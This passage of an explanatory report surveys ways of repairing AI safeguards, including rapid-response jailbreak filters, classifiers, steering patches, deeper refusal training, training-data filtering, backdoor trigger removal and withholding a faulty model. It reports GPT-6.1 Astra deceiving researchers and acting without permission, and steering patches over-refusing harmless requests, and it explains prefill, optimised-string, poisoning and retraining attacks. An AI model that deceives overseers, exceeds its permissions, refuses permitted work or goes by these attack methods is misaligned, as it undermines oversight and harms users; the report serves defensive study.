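The researchers tested this on six jailbreak strategies. For each one, they gave the defence between one and 25 successful examples, then tested it on new attacks of the same kind. They also tested it on an altered version of the strategy that was not in the examples, to imitate an attacker who adjusts a known jailbreak. One strategy, for instance, wrote requests in code, and its altered version used a different code. The harmful requests differed between sets of attacks, so a filter could not succeed by memorising them.

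They compared five ways of using the examples.

| Defence | What it did with the examples | How it performed |
|---|---|---|
| Text patterns | A model wrote patterns that matched the jailbreaks | Very well on the same strategies, much less well on altered ones |
| Retrained filter | The filter, itself a small language model, trained on them | Best on both |
| Similarity classifier | A simple classifier learned from numerical summaries of the prompts | Lost much of its effect on altered strategies |
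| Examples in the filter's prompt | The filter saw the five known jailbreaks most like each new message | Kept more of its effect on altered strategies |
| Added reminder | A model wrote a safety reminder to attach to the user's message | Sometimes did better on altered strategies, but gained little from extra examples |

After retraining on one example of each attack strategy, the filter cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on new attacks of the same kind and by 93.6% on altered ones, averaged across GPT-4o and two small open models. These are relative reductions, so if 50 of 100 altered attacks had worked before the fix, about three would still work after it.

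All five defences refused more harmless requests than the original system. Peng and colleagues measured this on WildChat, a collection of real messages to ChatGPT, and considered the increases acceptable. The retrained filter had the smallest increase. The researchers had set its threshold to keep the refusal rate on the training data unchanged, so the filter improved mainly by getting better at distinguishing jailbreaks from harmless messages rather than by becoming stricter. They add that the original filter had probably never been trained on WildChat, and that some of the improvement may have come from adapting to messages of that type.

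### Why the extra examples matter

A text pattern matches particular features of a message, so an attacker can get past it by changing those features. When a filter is trained on a thousand prompts that share a strategy but ask for different things in different words, any one phrase is less useful for detecting them, and the filter does best by learning to recognise the strategy.

One experiment supports this explanation. The average attack success rate was 12% when the researchers retrained the filter only on copies of the one observed jailbreak, and about 1.3% when they used the full set of generated variants. The same variants only halved the success rate against text patterns. The quality of the model that wrote the variants also mattered, but less consistently. Replacing the weakest model with the strongest cut successful attacks on the retrained filter by about 40%, though some models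 in between did worse than weaker ones.

The retrained filter therefore handles new wording better than most of the surface patches in the earlier cases, such as OpenAI's block on repeated single tokens. It is still a surface patch, because the model would answer as before without it.

Retraining can also create a new weakness. Peng and colleagues warned that attackers who knew about the method might design attacks around it. *Rapid Poison* later showed that attackers could corrupt the generated examples so that the filter blocks harmless messages or misses real jailbreaks. The paper also reports that Anthropic uses rapid response in its ASL-3 safeguards, a set of protections for its more capable models.

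### Filters that read the question with the answer

Anthropic has also developed filters that can be trained without an observed jailbreak. For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), researchers wrote rules describing harmful and acceptable content, had a model generate training examples from the rules, and trained one classifier to check requests and another to check replies. To cover a new threat, a developer can change the rules and generate new examples.

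This system had a gap that more examples might not have closed. The classifier for replies did not receive the requests, so it could pass an answer that seemed harmless by itself but was harmful as a response to the question. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the pair with one classifier that evaluates the reply together with the request. This took more computation, so they added a lighter classifier in front of it to select which conversations to check more closely. In the final version, this first stage is a probe, a very simple classifier that uses numbers the protected model has already computed. Fable 5's safeguard against hacking later used a similar arrangement.

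Anthropic paid testers to try to make each version answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Version | High-risk holes | Attempts | Extra computing, relative to the separate classifiers | Real traffic refused |
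|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and reply | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for both | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe first | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The saving in computing is very large, but the gain in security is harder to judge from so few holes. At the third version's rate, testers would have found one or two holes in 198,000 attempts, so finding one is no evidence that the final version is safer than the third. The improvement over the separate classifiers looks more likely to be real, since at the classifiers' rate, testers would have found nearly four.

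Cunningham and colleagues compare the final refusal rate of 0.05% with 0.38% for the system published in 2025. But the version they tested with separate classifiers refused only 0.073%, and compared with that version, the recent progress on false positives looks much smaller.

Nobody in the paid programme found a jailbreak that got either of the last two versions to answer all eight questions in that much detail, despite about 1,700 hours of work on the final one. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the third version, using automated tools and a lot of effort. A paid programme's count of jailbreaks can therefore leave out ones that the most skilled attackers would find.

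### A patch of fifty invented words

A business that runs an open-weight model on its own computers may wait months for a repaired version. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small add-on that a vendor could send out in the meantime. It is a set of 50 artificial tokens that the model reads before every message, much like a system prompt. Each token is a list of numbers found by training and need not correspond to a real word. The model itself does not change, and the tokens add 0.003% to the size of Llama-2-7B.

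The vendor needs a second, safer model to copy. Ideally, training would find the patch P that minimises the average, over many prompts x, of

D(M′(x), M(P, x)),

where M′(x) is the safer model's set of probabilities for the next word, M(P, x) is the patched model's, and D measures the difference between them. But a vendor may be able to see only the safer model's text. The researchers therefore trained the patch to imitate the safer model's answers, then to prefer those answers to the original model's unsafe ones.

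The patch reduced Llama-2-7B's toxicity score by 69%. A LoRA adapter, an add-on that changes the model's internal calculations, reduced it by 73% but required about 200 times as many added numbers. The adapter slowed the model by 24%, compared with 2.5% for the patch. A plain instruction to generate safe responses did little, which suggests that learned tokens can achieve more than a hastily written system prompt.

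Combining patches worked badly. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic language, Llama-2-7B had a toxic rate of 100% without a patch and 43% with a toxicity patch. When the researchers averaged that patch with one for gender bias, the rate returned to 100%. When they trained a bias patch on top of the toxicity patch and used both, it was 83%. The best compromise was to train a single patch on toxicity and then on a mixture of both problems. This nearly eliminated explicit gender bias in the test, but the toxic rate was still 58%. These results give little support to the paper's description of its patches as composable. A vendor that released a new patch for each fault might undo its earlier repairs.

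Like the goblin line in Codex, the patch works only for users who leave it in place.

### Harmless requests close to the fault

Average refusal rates can hide a patch's negative effects on particular users. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) looked for these effects in requests that resemble the one a developer has just blocked. They tested eight open models on 15,314 prompts from public jailbreak collections, then used automatic sorting and manual review to select 400 cases in which a model had actually given usable harmful help.

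They built a small set of test prompts around each failure. Nineteen were harmful variants of the original request, including paraphrases, translations and misspellings. Of the ten harmless prompts, five kept the request's structure but asked for something innocent, and five reused its alarming words in an innocent question. A good patch should make the model refuse the original and its 19 variants but still answer the ten harmless prompts.

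All four patches tested use activation steering, which pushes a model towards refusing by adjusting its internal numbers as it runs. AST pushes on every request, CAST only when the model's internal activity meets a condition, and AdaSteer and AlphaSteer vary how hard they push. The table gives results for two of the four models in the main tests.

| Patch | Llama 8B: harmful refused | Llama 8B: harmless answered | Gemma 4B: harmful refused | Gemma 4B: harmless answered |
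|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 97.1% | 18.2% | 98.8% |
| AST | 88.4% | 47.8% | 87.1% | 28.4% |
| CAST | 81.5% | 70.8% | 58.5% | 76.8% |
| AdaSteer | 88.5% | 65.3% | 87.6% | 86.7% |
| AlphaSteer | 87.7% | 73.8% | 65.8% | 94.8% |

AST made Gemma refuse most of the harmful requests, but also more than 70% of the harmless ones. AdaSteer refused as many of the harmful requests and far fewer of the harmless ones. No method was best everywhere. On a third model, Qwen 3B, AlphaSteer refused 92.5% of the harmful prompts and answered 94.2% of the harmless ones, but on Llama it often refused harmless questions that had the same structure as a harmful one.

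Much of this damage would not show up on a standard multiple-choice test of broad knowledge such as MMLU. With CAST, Llama's MMLU score fell by only 0.07 percentage points, while the share of nearby harmless requests it answered fell by 26.3 points.

Canesse and colleagues tested steering on fairly small models, so their figures don't apply to a retrained filter. But their method exposes a gap in the evidence for such filters. Peng and colleagues counted refusals across ordinary ChatGPT messages, and Cunningham and colleagues counted them across Anthropic's traffic. Few of those messages resemble a jailbreak. A filter could refuse 0.05% of all traffic and still block a large share of toxicologists' questions, just as Fable 5's fallback rate could look low overall but high to security workers.

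### When the attacker can respond

The main objection to these results is that most of the attacks were prepared in advance. Peng and colleagues created their altered jailbreaks without reference to the retrained filter, so no attacker studied its refusals and changed the attack in response. A filter can do very well on such a test and still fail soon after release.

Fixed tests can also exaggerate a new model's improvement over an old one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company generated its fixed jailbreak prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, so those models' low scores are expected. To make the test harder for Astra, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker model that was not used in Astra's training. It also ran separate tests with attackers that read the model's answers and adjust over several turns. These tests leave out the classifiers that protect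 the model in actual use.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, lets its experts adapt as they go. By December 2025, when AISI published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, they had found universal jailbreaks in every system they had tested.

How long it took to jailbreak each model is more informative than whether the attempt succeeded. An expert needed ten minutes to get past one model's safeguards against biological misuse, but over seven hours to do the same with a model released six months later. The first jailbreak used a publicly known weakness, while the second required the expert to invent a new attack. Rapid response is meant to block known jailbreaks, and AISI lists faster repair of universal jailbreaks among the reasons for the improvement, along with safety training and better monitoring, but does not estimate how much each contributed.

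Progress has been uneven. Davies (2025), who leads AISI's team of attackers, writes in *State of Jailbreaks* that a jailbreak takes about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Companies have concentrated their filters on biology, and AISI suggests that subjects with fewer harmless uses may also be easier to defend. Hacking is harder to defend because it has many harmless uses. Even so, The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

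Real attacks could take more or less time than these tests. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts, who may also have help from the developer. OpenAI, for tests of its biological safeguards, gave the institute unreleased prototypes and access to the reasoning of its monitoring models, and switched off some of its enforcement. But a determined group of attackers could spend much more than seven hours, and once one of them succeeds, the others can copy the result in minutes.

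### One try, two hundred tries and a closed account

If a filter stops 99% of jailbreak attempts, an attacker with one try has a 1% chance of success. With 200 independent tries, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%, by the same calculation as for Fable 5's classifier. OpenAI also accounts for repeated attempts in Astra's adaptive tests, where the model passes against an attacker with n attempts only if it resists all n.

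Real tries are not independent, and this can help either side. The filter may stop 200 slight variations of one idea for the same reason. In the extreme case, 1% of ideas always work and the rest never do, so an attacker who sticks to one idea still has only a 1% chance after 200 tries. But attackers also learn from refusals. If the chance per try rises from 1% to 2% after the first 50, the chance of at least one success in 200 tries is about 97%.

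The calculation also assumes that nobody is monitoring the attempts. If the company closes an account after ten blocked attempts, the chance of success before that happens is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or just under 10%, and an attacker who wants 200 tries needs 20 accounts. Opening them takes time and perhaps money, and may attract attention. Automated attacks are especially conspicuous. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a demonstration in which AISI's software sent a model thousands of questions and prompts before the attack succeeded. A company that monitored its accounts would almost certainly notice an ordinary customer doing that.

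Strict bans also punish honest users. If a filter wrongly blocks 5% of a security worker's requests, they will reach ten blocks after about 200 requests, perhaps within a week. A company can respond more gently by tightening the limits on a suspicious account. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a version of this for accounts that the company considers higher-risk. The model refuses a wider range of risky hacking requests from these accounts, and OpenAI monitors more of their activity. The company also retests the model against old jailbreaks and has a team responding to new ones around the clock. It warns that these checks will sometimes slow or stop legitimate work.

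Monitoring also matters to rapid response because a developer cannot retrain a filter on a jailbreak it has not noticed. Peng and colleagues assumed that the developer could recognise a harmful answer after sending it, even if checking every answer beforehand would be too slow or expensive. Detecting harm only afterwards always lets the first successful attacker through. They therefore thought the approach would suit misuse that takes many exchanges over a long period, since the developer could block the jailbreak partway through, but would be inadequate where a single answer could do serious harm.

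## Repairs made in training

A filter doesn't change the model itself, so anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can leave the filter out. A repair made in training does change the model, so copies of the model include it. Developers already give most chat models one such repair, safety training, which follows the main training and teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. Like a filter, safety training can be a superficial fix.

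### The first few words of a refusal

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) studied two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, each of which has a chat version with safety training and a base version without it. Given 330 harmful instructions, the Llama chat model began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started each answer with an apology and a refusal. For Gemma's base model, the same opening reduced the rate from 85.4% to 1.0%.

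The base models had never been trained to refuse. In ordinary text, people who write "I apologize, but I cannot" rarely go on to do what they were asked, and the models continued that pattern. A model can therefore do well on a standard test after safety training that changes only how its answers begin.

This seems to be what had happened. The researchers took a set of harmful answers and compared the probabilities that the chat and base versions gave to each successive token. The two versions differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less after that. The probability of a harmful answer is

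P(answer) = P(opening) × P(rest, given the opening).

Suppose safety training cuts the chance that the model starts a harmful answer from 50% to 0.1%, but leaves the chance that it continues once started at 90%. The model will then give a harmful answer about once in 1,100 attempts, which looks excellent in a test. But anyone who gets it past the opening still has a 90% chance of getting the rest.

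The usual methods of safety training make this outcome likely. People who write example answers for training don't write ones that start explaining a crime and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, once nearly all of the model's own answers start with a refusal, training has few chances to penalise what comes after a bad start.

Anyone running an open-weight model can write the start of its answer, and in 2024 Anthropic let programmers do the same with Claude. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the Llama chat model produced harmful content 42.1% of the time, rising to 57.0% with 40 tokens. Other attacks exploit the same weakness indirectly. Some search for odd strings of text that make the model more likely to begin by agreeing to the request. Others change the settings that control randomness and ask repeatedly until the model begins that way.

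Retraining also undid the refusals quickly. Six small updates on 100 harmful examples raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the largest changes were again in the first few tokens.

### Teaching a model to stop halfway

As a remedy, Qi and colleagues trained the chat model on answers that begin harmfully and then break off into a refusal. Such text is barely coherent, so neither a human writer nor the model would normally produce it. They used 256 of these examples, with up to 100 tokens of harmful text before the refusal, and mixed in ordinary instructions so that the model would keep its other behaviour. Half the time, they left out the harmful opening and trained the model on a plain refusal.

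| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised string, first test set | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimised string, second test set | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Altered randomness settings, first test set | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Altered randomness settings, second test set | 84.3% | 1.0% |

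The repair slightly lowered the model's score on a general test of helpfulness, where the share of comparisons it won against an older OpenAI model fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. The repair worked most consistently against supplied openings, as expected, since the new training examples looked just like them. Attacks using optimised strings still succeeded almost one time in five.

The repaired model also kept more of its refusals when customers retrained it for harmless purposes, but retraining on harmful examples could still break it. For companies that let customers retrain a hosted model, the researchers designed a training rule that strongly resists changes to the first five tokens. With this rule, the attack success rate after training on harmful examples was 4.6% instead of 88.9%. Llama learned somewhat less from a set of school mathematics problems, scoring 37.4% instead of 41.7%, while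 Gemma's score did not fall. The rule does not protect open-weight models, because an attacker who has the files can use the ordinary training method.

Later work has trained models to resist giving harmful answers beyond the opening words. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares safety training done in stages with a standard method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The staged training suppressed the text between the 20th and 100th tokens of a harmful answer nearly three times as strongly, and the models better resisted attacks that supply the opening of such an answer.

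*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) suggests that part of the problem is that models don't make full use of what they have already computed. Partway through a harmful answer, a model's internal numbers contain a signal that the text is harmful. This signal is barely detectable at the words being written, but it becomes clear when the researchers insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. A company could run this check on its own servers, but somebody running a private copy of the model could leave it out, like any filter.

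### Leaving the knowledge out

A model trained to refuse still has the knowledge it withholds, however deep the refusals go. *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) warns that this can also be true of models whose developers say they have removed something. A model that no longer answers may still have facts that come back after harmless retraining, or skills it built on the unwanted data, so tests of its answers cannot prove that the data's influence is gone.

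In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), mostly from the non-profit EleutherAI and the UK's AISI, avoided this problem by training models from scratch on text filtered to exclude the material. The models had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The researchers aimed to keep out knowledge of biology that is harmless itself but tends to go with knowledge of biological weapons.

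The full filter had two steps. A program first kept every document containing fewer than two words from a list, which was more than 90% of documents. A small classifier then selected which of the rest to discard. The whole process used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded every document with two or more listed words, about one in twelve.

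The standard multiple-choice test can overstate what a model knows, because always picking the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and also used a version in which the model never sees the choices side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on general knowledge and common sense did not fall.

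O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted relearning it far better than any of the alternatives. Earlier protections had failed within a few hundred steps. Circuit breaking, one of the best of them, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. It quickly stopped working even when the researchers retrained the model on Wikipedia articles unrelated to weapons.

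Ten thousand training steps took only 17 hours on two processors, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that an attacker who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They think good training data may be harder to get. The collection they used and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble.

The protection fails if someone gives the model the missing information. The filtered models did well when a question came with a scientific abstract containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking fixed this, but an attack that combined retraining with supplied text beat every defence. The gap is less of a concern because a person who can find the right abstract can also read it. It could even be useful for a hosted model, because the company could give only vetted users access to a database of the missing knowledge.

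Filtering also seems to work badly on tendencies. When other researchers filtered toxic text out of the training data, their models were sometimes easier to jailbreak after safety training than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that models learn precise facts from a few documents but can develop a tendency, such as rudeness or compliance, without any particular document. If so, deleting flattering text could not have prevented GPT-4o's flattery, and OpenAI was right to remove the reward as well as the creature words in its goblin repair.

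*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes two more drawbacks of data filtering that earlier studies found. Discarding whole documents wastes useful text, because unwanted passages often sit inside otherwise good documents. This is the reason for filtering individual tokens instead. It can also be harder to teach a model to refuse questions about a subject it has seen little of in training.

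### Moonshot's smaller dose of hacking data

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot tried removal on a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has roughly 3 trillion parameters and whose files it was about to publish. Moonshot had reason not to rely on refusals. NIST, the American standards agency, reported that in British and American government tests, the safeguards of the previous model, Kimi K3, had not stopped it from attempting to develop exploits.

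Moonshot found that the model's hacking ability had grown steadily during the later stages of training. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company traced this to security material mixed into its general data and to security tasks used in reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks. It also trained a version with both left in, which allows a direct comparison.

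The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code that the model chose. The version with the security data succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks and the released version on 81.0%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 succeeded on 33.3%. The released model therefore kept about five sixths of the improvement over Kimi K3 without the data that Moonshot blamed for that improvement.

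The drop may matter more than it appears to, because the failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. If an attack needed five such exploits in a row, each independent of the others and attempted only once, the full version would succeed 61% of the time and the released one 35%. Harder tasks might also separate the two versions more, since the full version already scores over 90% on this test. But attackers can usually try again, and 81% is a high score for a model that anyone can download.

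General skill is the most likely reason the drop was small. A model learns most of what it needs to write an exploit from ordinary programming, and Opus 5 had similarly got better at finding flaws without being trained on cyber tasks. The biology facts in *Deep Ignorance* are different, because a model cannot learn the result of an experiment from general reading that never mentions it.

Moonshot's test is imperfect evidence for this, though. Maier describes removal from the later stages of training, and K3.1 Pro builds on the same base model as K3, so the base may have learned a good deal about hacking before the removal began. A developer that filtered all its training data from the start, as O'Brien and colleagues did, might see a larger drop.

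Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, tested the idea under more controlled conditions. They withheld the training signal for single skills from models of chess, Othello, chemical formulas and other material. One chess model had never been explicitly trained to respond to check, yet it ranked the legal responses almost as well as a model that had. When the researchers later supplied the withheld data, the models needed only a small fraction of the amount an untrained model would, and the fraction shrank as the models improved. They learned a different rule of equal difficulty much more slowly, so the rest of the training had probably made the missing skill easier to learn. A model with 7 billion parameters learned a withheld programming language in the same way.

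They conclude that filtering delays a capability. This also casts some doubt on how well the results of *Deep Ignorance* will generalize, since O'Brien and colleagues stopped training their models early, and the models were weaker than other open models of their size. A stronger model might recover the missing biology in fewer steps. The difference probably depends on how much of the subject can be worked out from general principles, and it seems that much of hacking can be. Old exploits are also public and plentiful, so an attacker would not have to pay $200,000 for retraining data.

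Moonshot still met its stated aim, which was modest. The company said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*). By Moonshot's own figures, a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7% on the same test, so K3.1 Pro was not the best open model for an attacker to download. It would have been ahead of DeepSeek's model if Moonshot had left the security data in.

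Other developers now do the same. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists collections of exploits, malware source code and practical hacking guidance among the material left out of Beam's training. Beam's developers also added refusal training, and they describe the model's ability to attack systems on its own as competent but limited. Because they used both measures, that result cannot show how much leaving out the data contributed.

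### Cutting a hidden trigger out of a model

A developer that finds a fault in a finished model would rather repair it than train a new one. *Patcher* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) studies how to repair the weights directly for one fault, which an attacker causes by slipping poisoned examples into the data that a company uses to adapt a model. The model then refuses harmful requests as usual, unless they contain a secret trigger. In one example, the trigger is a phrase stating the current year, which no sensible filter would block.

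Ordinary tests will not find such a fault, because the attacker also includes training examples in which the model refuses the same requests without the trigger. The first sign may be a single report from a user who got an answer the model should not have given. Gao and colleagues argue that earlier repairs tend to fix only the reported request, so the trigger still works with other requests.

Patcher begins by working out which words in the reported request were responsible. It takes the model's harmful answer and calculates, for every token i in the request, a score

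sᵢ = size of the change in log P(answer) when token i changes slightly.

Trigger words should score much higher than ordinary ones, because the poisoned training tied the answer to them. Patcher uses a simple sorting method to split the words into high-scoring and low-scoring groups, then treats the high-scoring group as the trigger. This doesn't require knowing the trigger's length in advance.

Patcher then puts the suspected trigger into many other harmful requests, varying its position but keeping its words in order, and trains the model to refuse them all. Rapid response is similar, but it retrains a filter instead of the model. To limit side effects, Patcher's training penalises changes in how the model answers harmless requests and harmful requests without the trigger. Zhao and colleagues used the same kind of penalty to keep goblins inside one persona.

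Gao and colleagues report that Patcher neutralised several kinds of trigger with little computation, while preserving the models' usefulness and their resistance to ordinary jailbreaks. It also worked against triggers designed to evade it. Researchers had planted these faults, and someone defending a deployed model would be less certain what was wrong. The method always produces a high-scoring group, even when the reported request contained no trigger and the model had simply failed to refuse. The researchers tested such ambiguous cases and found the method reliable, and the extra refusal training should help somewhat in those cases anyway.

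The design seems likely to have two weaknesses. A report can expose only the trigger it contains, so a second trigger could survive the repair. The patch also teaches the model a fixed refusal sentence, and Qi and colleagues' results raise doubt about whether this kind of training affects more than the opening words of a response. Separately, once both versions of a model are in circulation, outsiders can compare them, as they could when training text was deleted.

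### Keeping a faulty model back

OpenAI's problem in September 2026 was different because its tests had found faults in a model that nobody outside the company was using yet. It had launched GPT-6 Astra at the start of the month and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Gangwar (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* that the new model was supposed to be much better at working without human help. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that on 28 September OpenAI confirmed it would not release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

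Besides acting without permission, the model had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers during testing. Saachi Jain said it did worse than its predecessor. A new model can be safer than most and still behave worse than the one it replaces, and users who switched from GPT-6 Astra would have got a more capable but less well-behaved assistant.

As a quick fix, OpenAI could presumably have added a line to the system prompt telling the model to ask before acting, much as it told GPT-5.5 not to mention goblins. But in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, a prompt that forbade cheating had no effect on a model that had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning. Deception also makes a patch harder to trust, because a model that sometimes misleads its testers may pass a test without having improved.

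In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and said that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. It is hard to tell what had changed, because the reasons given for the cancellation describe how GPT-6.1 behaved but not what caused it, whereas OpenAI named the reward responsible for the goblins. GPT-6.2 could have come from corrected training or from another attempt that happened to go better. Both would pass the same tests, but only corrected training would make the fault less likely to return in the next model.

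The visible consequences were a delay of a month or two and the loss of whatever OpenAI had spent on training the model. Users avoided the model's faults but also went without its improvements. Attackers learned only that one unreleased model had been overeager and dishonest, which is of little use without access to it.

### What each repair costs, and who can use it

| Repair | Time and cost | Side effects | Hold against variants | Open-weight copies |
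|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals that start mid-answer (Qi and colleagues) | A short round of extra training | Slightly less helpful | Good on supplied openings, partial on optimised strings | Included in the files, but harmful retraining can remove it |
| Filtering all training data (O'Brien and colleagues) | Under 1% more computing, but only for a model trained from scratch | None on general tests; some good text lost | Good until someone supplies the missing facts | The most durable protection tested |
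| Filtering later stages (Moonshot) | Repeating those stages | General coding data kept; probably less help to defenders | Weak, because general skill fills the gap | Included in the files |
| Removing a trigger (Gao and colleagues) | One report, the model's files and a small clean dataset | Little, by the researchers' account | Covers new requests with the same trigger | Works for owners who apply it |
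| Withholding the model (OpenAI) | A delay, and the cost of training | Improvements withheld too | No outsider can try any | Possible only before release |

Training a new model is the slowest of these repairs, but it lasts best. A company that hosts its model can tolerate the delay because a filter can cover the fault in the meantime. Hadley (2026) adds in *Guardrails Under Test* that such a company can see who is using its model and withdraw it if necessary. The publisher of an open-weight model can do none of this once people have the files.

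For open models, therefore, when a problem is fixed matters more than how quickly. The developer has to finish refusal training and data filtering before releasing the files, and fixes for problems found later can only go into the next version. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its own service on about 24 October and promised the files by 4 November, which gave outside testers about eleven days to find problems that the company could still correct in every copy.

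## What developers disclose about jailbreaks and safeguards

A developer that adds or repairs a safeguard has to decide how much to tell people about it. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it included a safeguard that limited the model's help with building advanced AI systems, but did not tell users when a limit applied to them. Within two days, after many complaints, Anthropic agreed to make the limits visible.

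### Limits that users could not see

Anthropic had announced that Fable 5 would give weakened replies to some requests without telling the user, but only in one paragraph of the 319-page system card, the document that reports the model's safety tests. Willison (2026) quotes the original wording in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. The limits applied to work on leading language models, such as designing AI chips or the systems that train large models. Anthropic would weaken the replies by, for instance, altering the prompt or steering the model's internal activity. For requests about hacking or biology, users saw a notice that a weaker model was answering. Anthropic expected the hidden limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

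According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company set the limits because it worried about speeding up other developers, whose models might become as dangerous as its own without comparable safeguards, though it was unsure how serious this risk was. It didn't explain why it had hidden the limits until it apologised for hiding them. In a statement quoted in Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026), the company said that a visible safeguard takes time to build because people can probe it, so it has to be robust. It said that a hidden safeguard could be narrower, and that it could release one sooner with very few false positives.

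Suppose an attacker sends 20 versions of a forbidden request. If every blocked version brings a notice, the attacker learns which of the 20 the filter blocked. Without notices, the attacker has to guess from the quality of each reply, and a reply may be poor for reasons unrelated to the filter. The developer of a visible filter therefore needs a wider safety margin, which blocks more harmless requests.

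This argument is weaker for Fable 5's hidden limits than for most safeguards. People who build advanced models can often tell when advice about their own work is bad, or can test the model with a question they already know the answer to. The system card had also described what to look for. Secrecy would probably work better against someone who cannot judge the model's replies.

Critics felt that a tool should either do what a user asks or show a notice that it won't, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Secrecy also makes false positives more harmful. A researcher who gets a notice can use another model, but one who gets a deliberately weakened answer may build an experiment on it. At 0.03%, the limits would affect 300 requests in a million. Because nobody could tell which ones, anyone working in the field had reason to distrust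 every disappointing answer.

Some of the critics Goldman quoted went further. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the "secret sabotage" supported people who say that AI companies use safety to justify monopolies. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected to the limits themselves, because Anthropic could still use its best model for research that it was obstructing elsewhere. Making the limits visible did not address his objection. Zvi Mowshowitz accepted in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 The System Card* that Anthropic had legitimate reasons for the limits, but called concealing them a serious mistake.

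Flagged requests now go visibly to Opus 4.8, and API users also receive a reason for the refusal. This helps both honest users and attackers. Anthropic has not withdrawn its claim that visible safeguards are easier to probe, but it decided that hiding them from users was "the wrong tradeoff". An Anthropic spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined its filters.

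### Grading a jailbreak

In the same week, people disagreed about what counted as a serious jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that a hacker claimed to have broken the model's safeguards soon after launch, and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak. The government then imposed export controls over a different bypass, which Anthropic considered minor. AI companies had no common scale for grading jailbreaks like the one software companies have for grading flaws.

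In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale covers only jailbreaks that help with hacking, and scores each on four axes.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | The model produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
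| Breadth | The technique works on a single software flaw | It works on many targets and types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attacker needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | It is already public, or almost anyone could find it |

The sum of the scores gives one of five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. Assessors can raise the calculated level if they think it understates the danger, but they cannot lower it.

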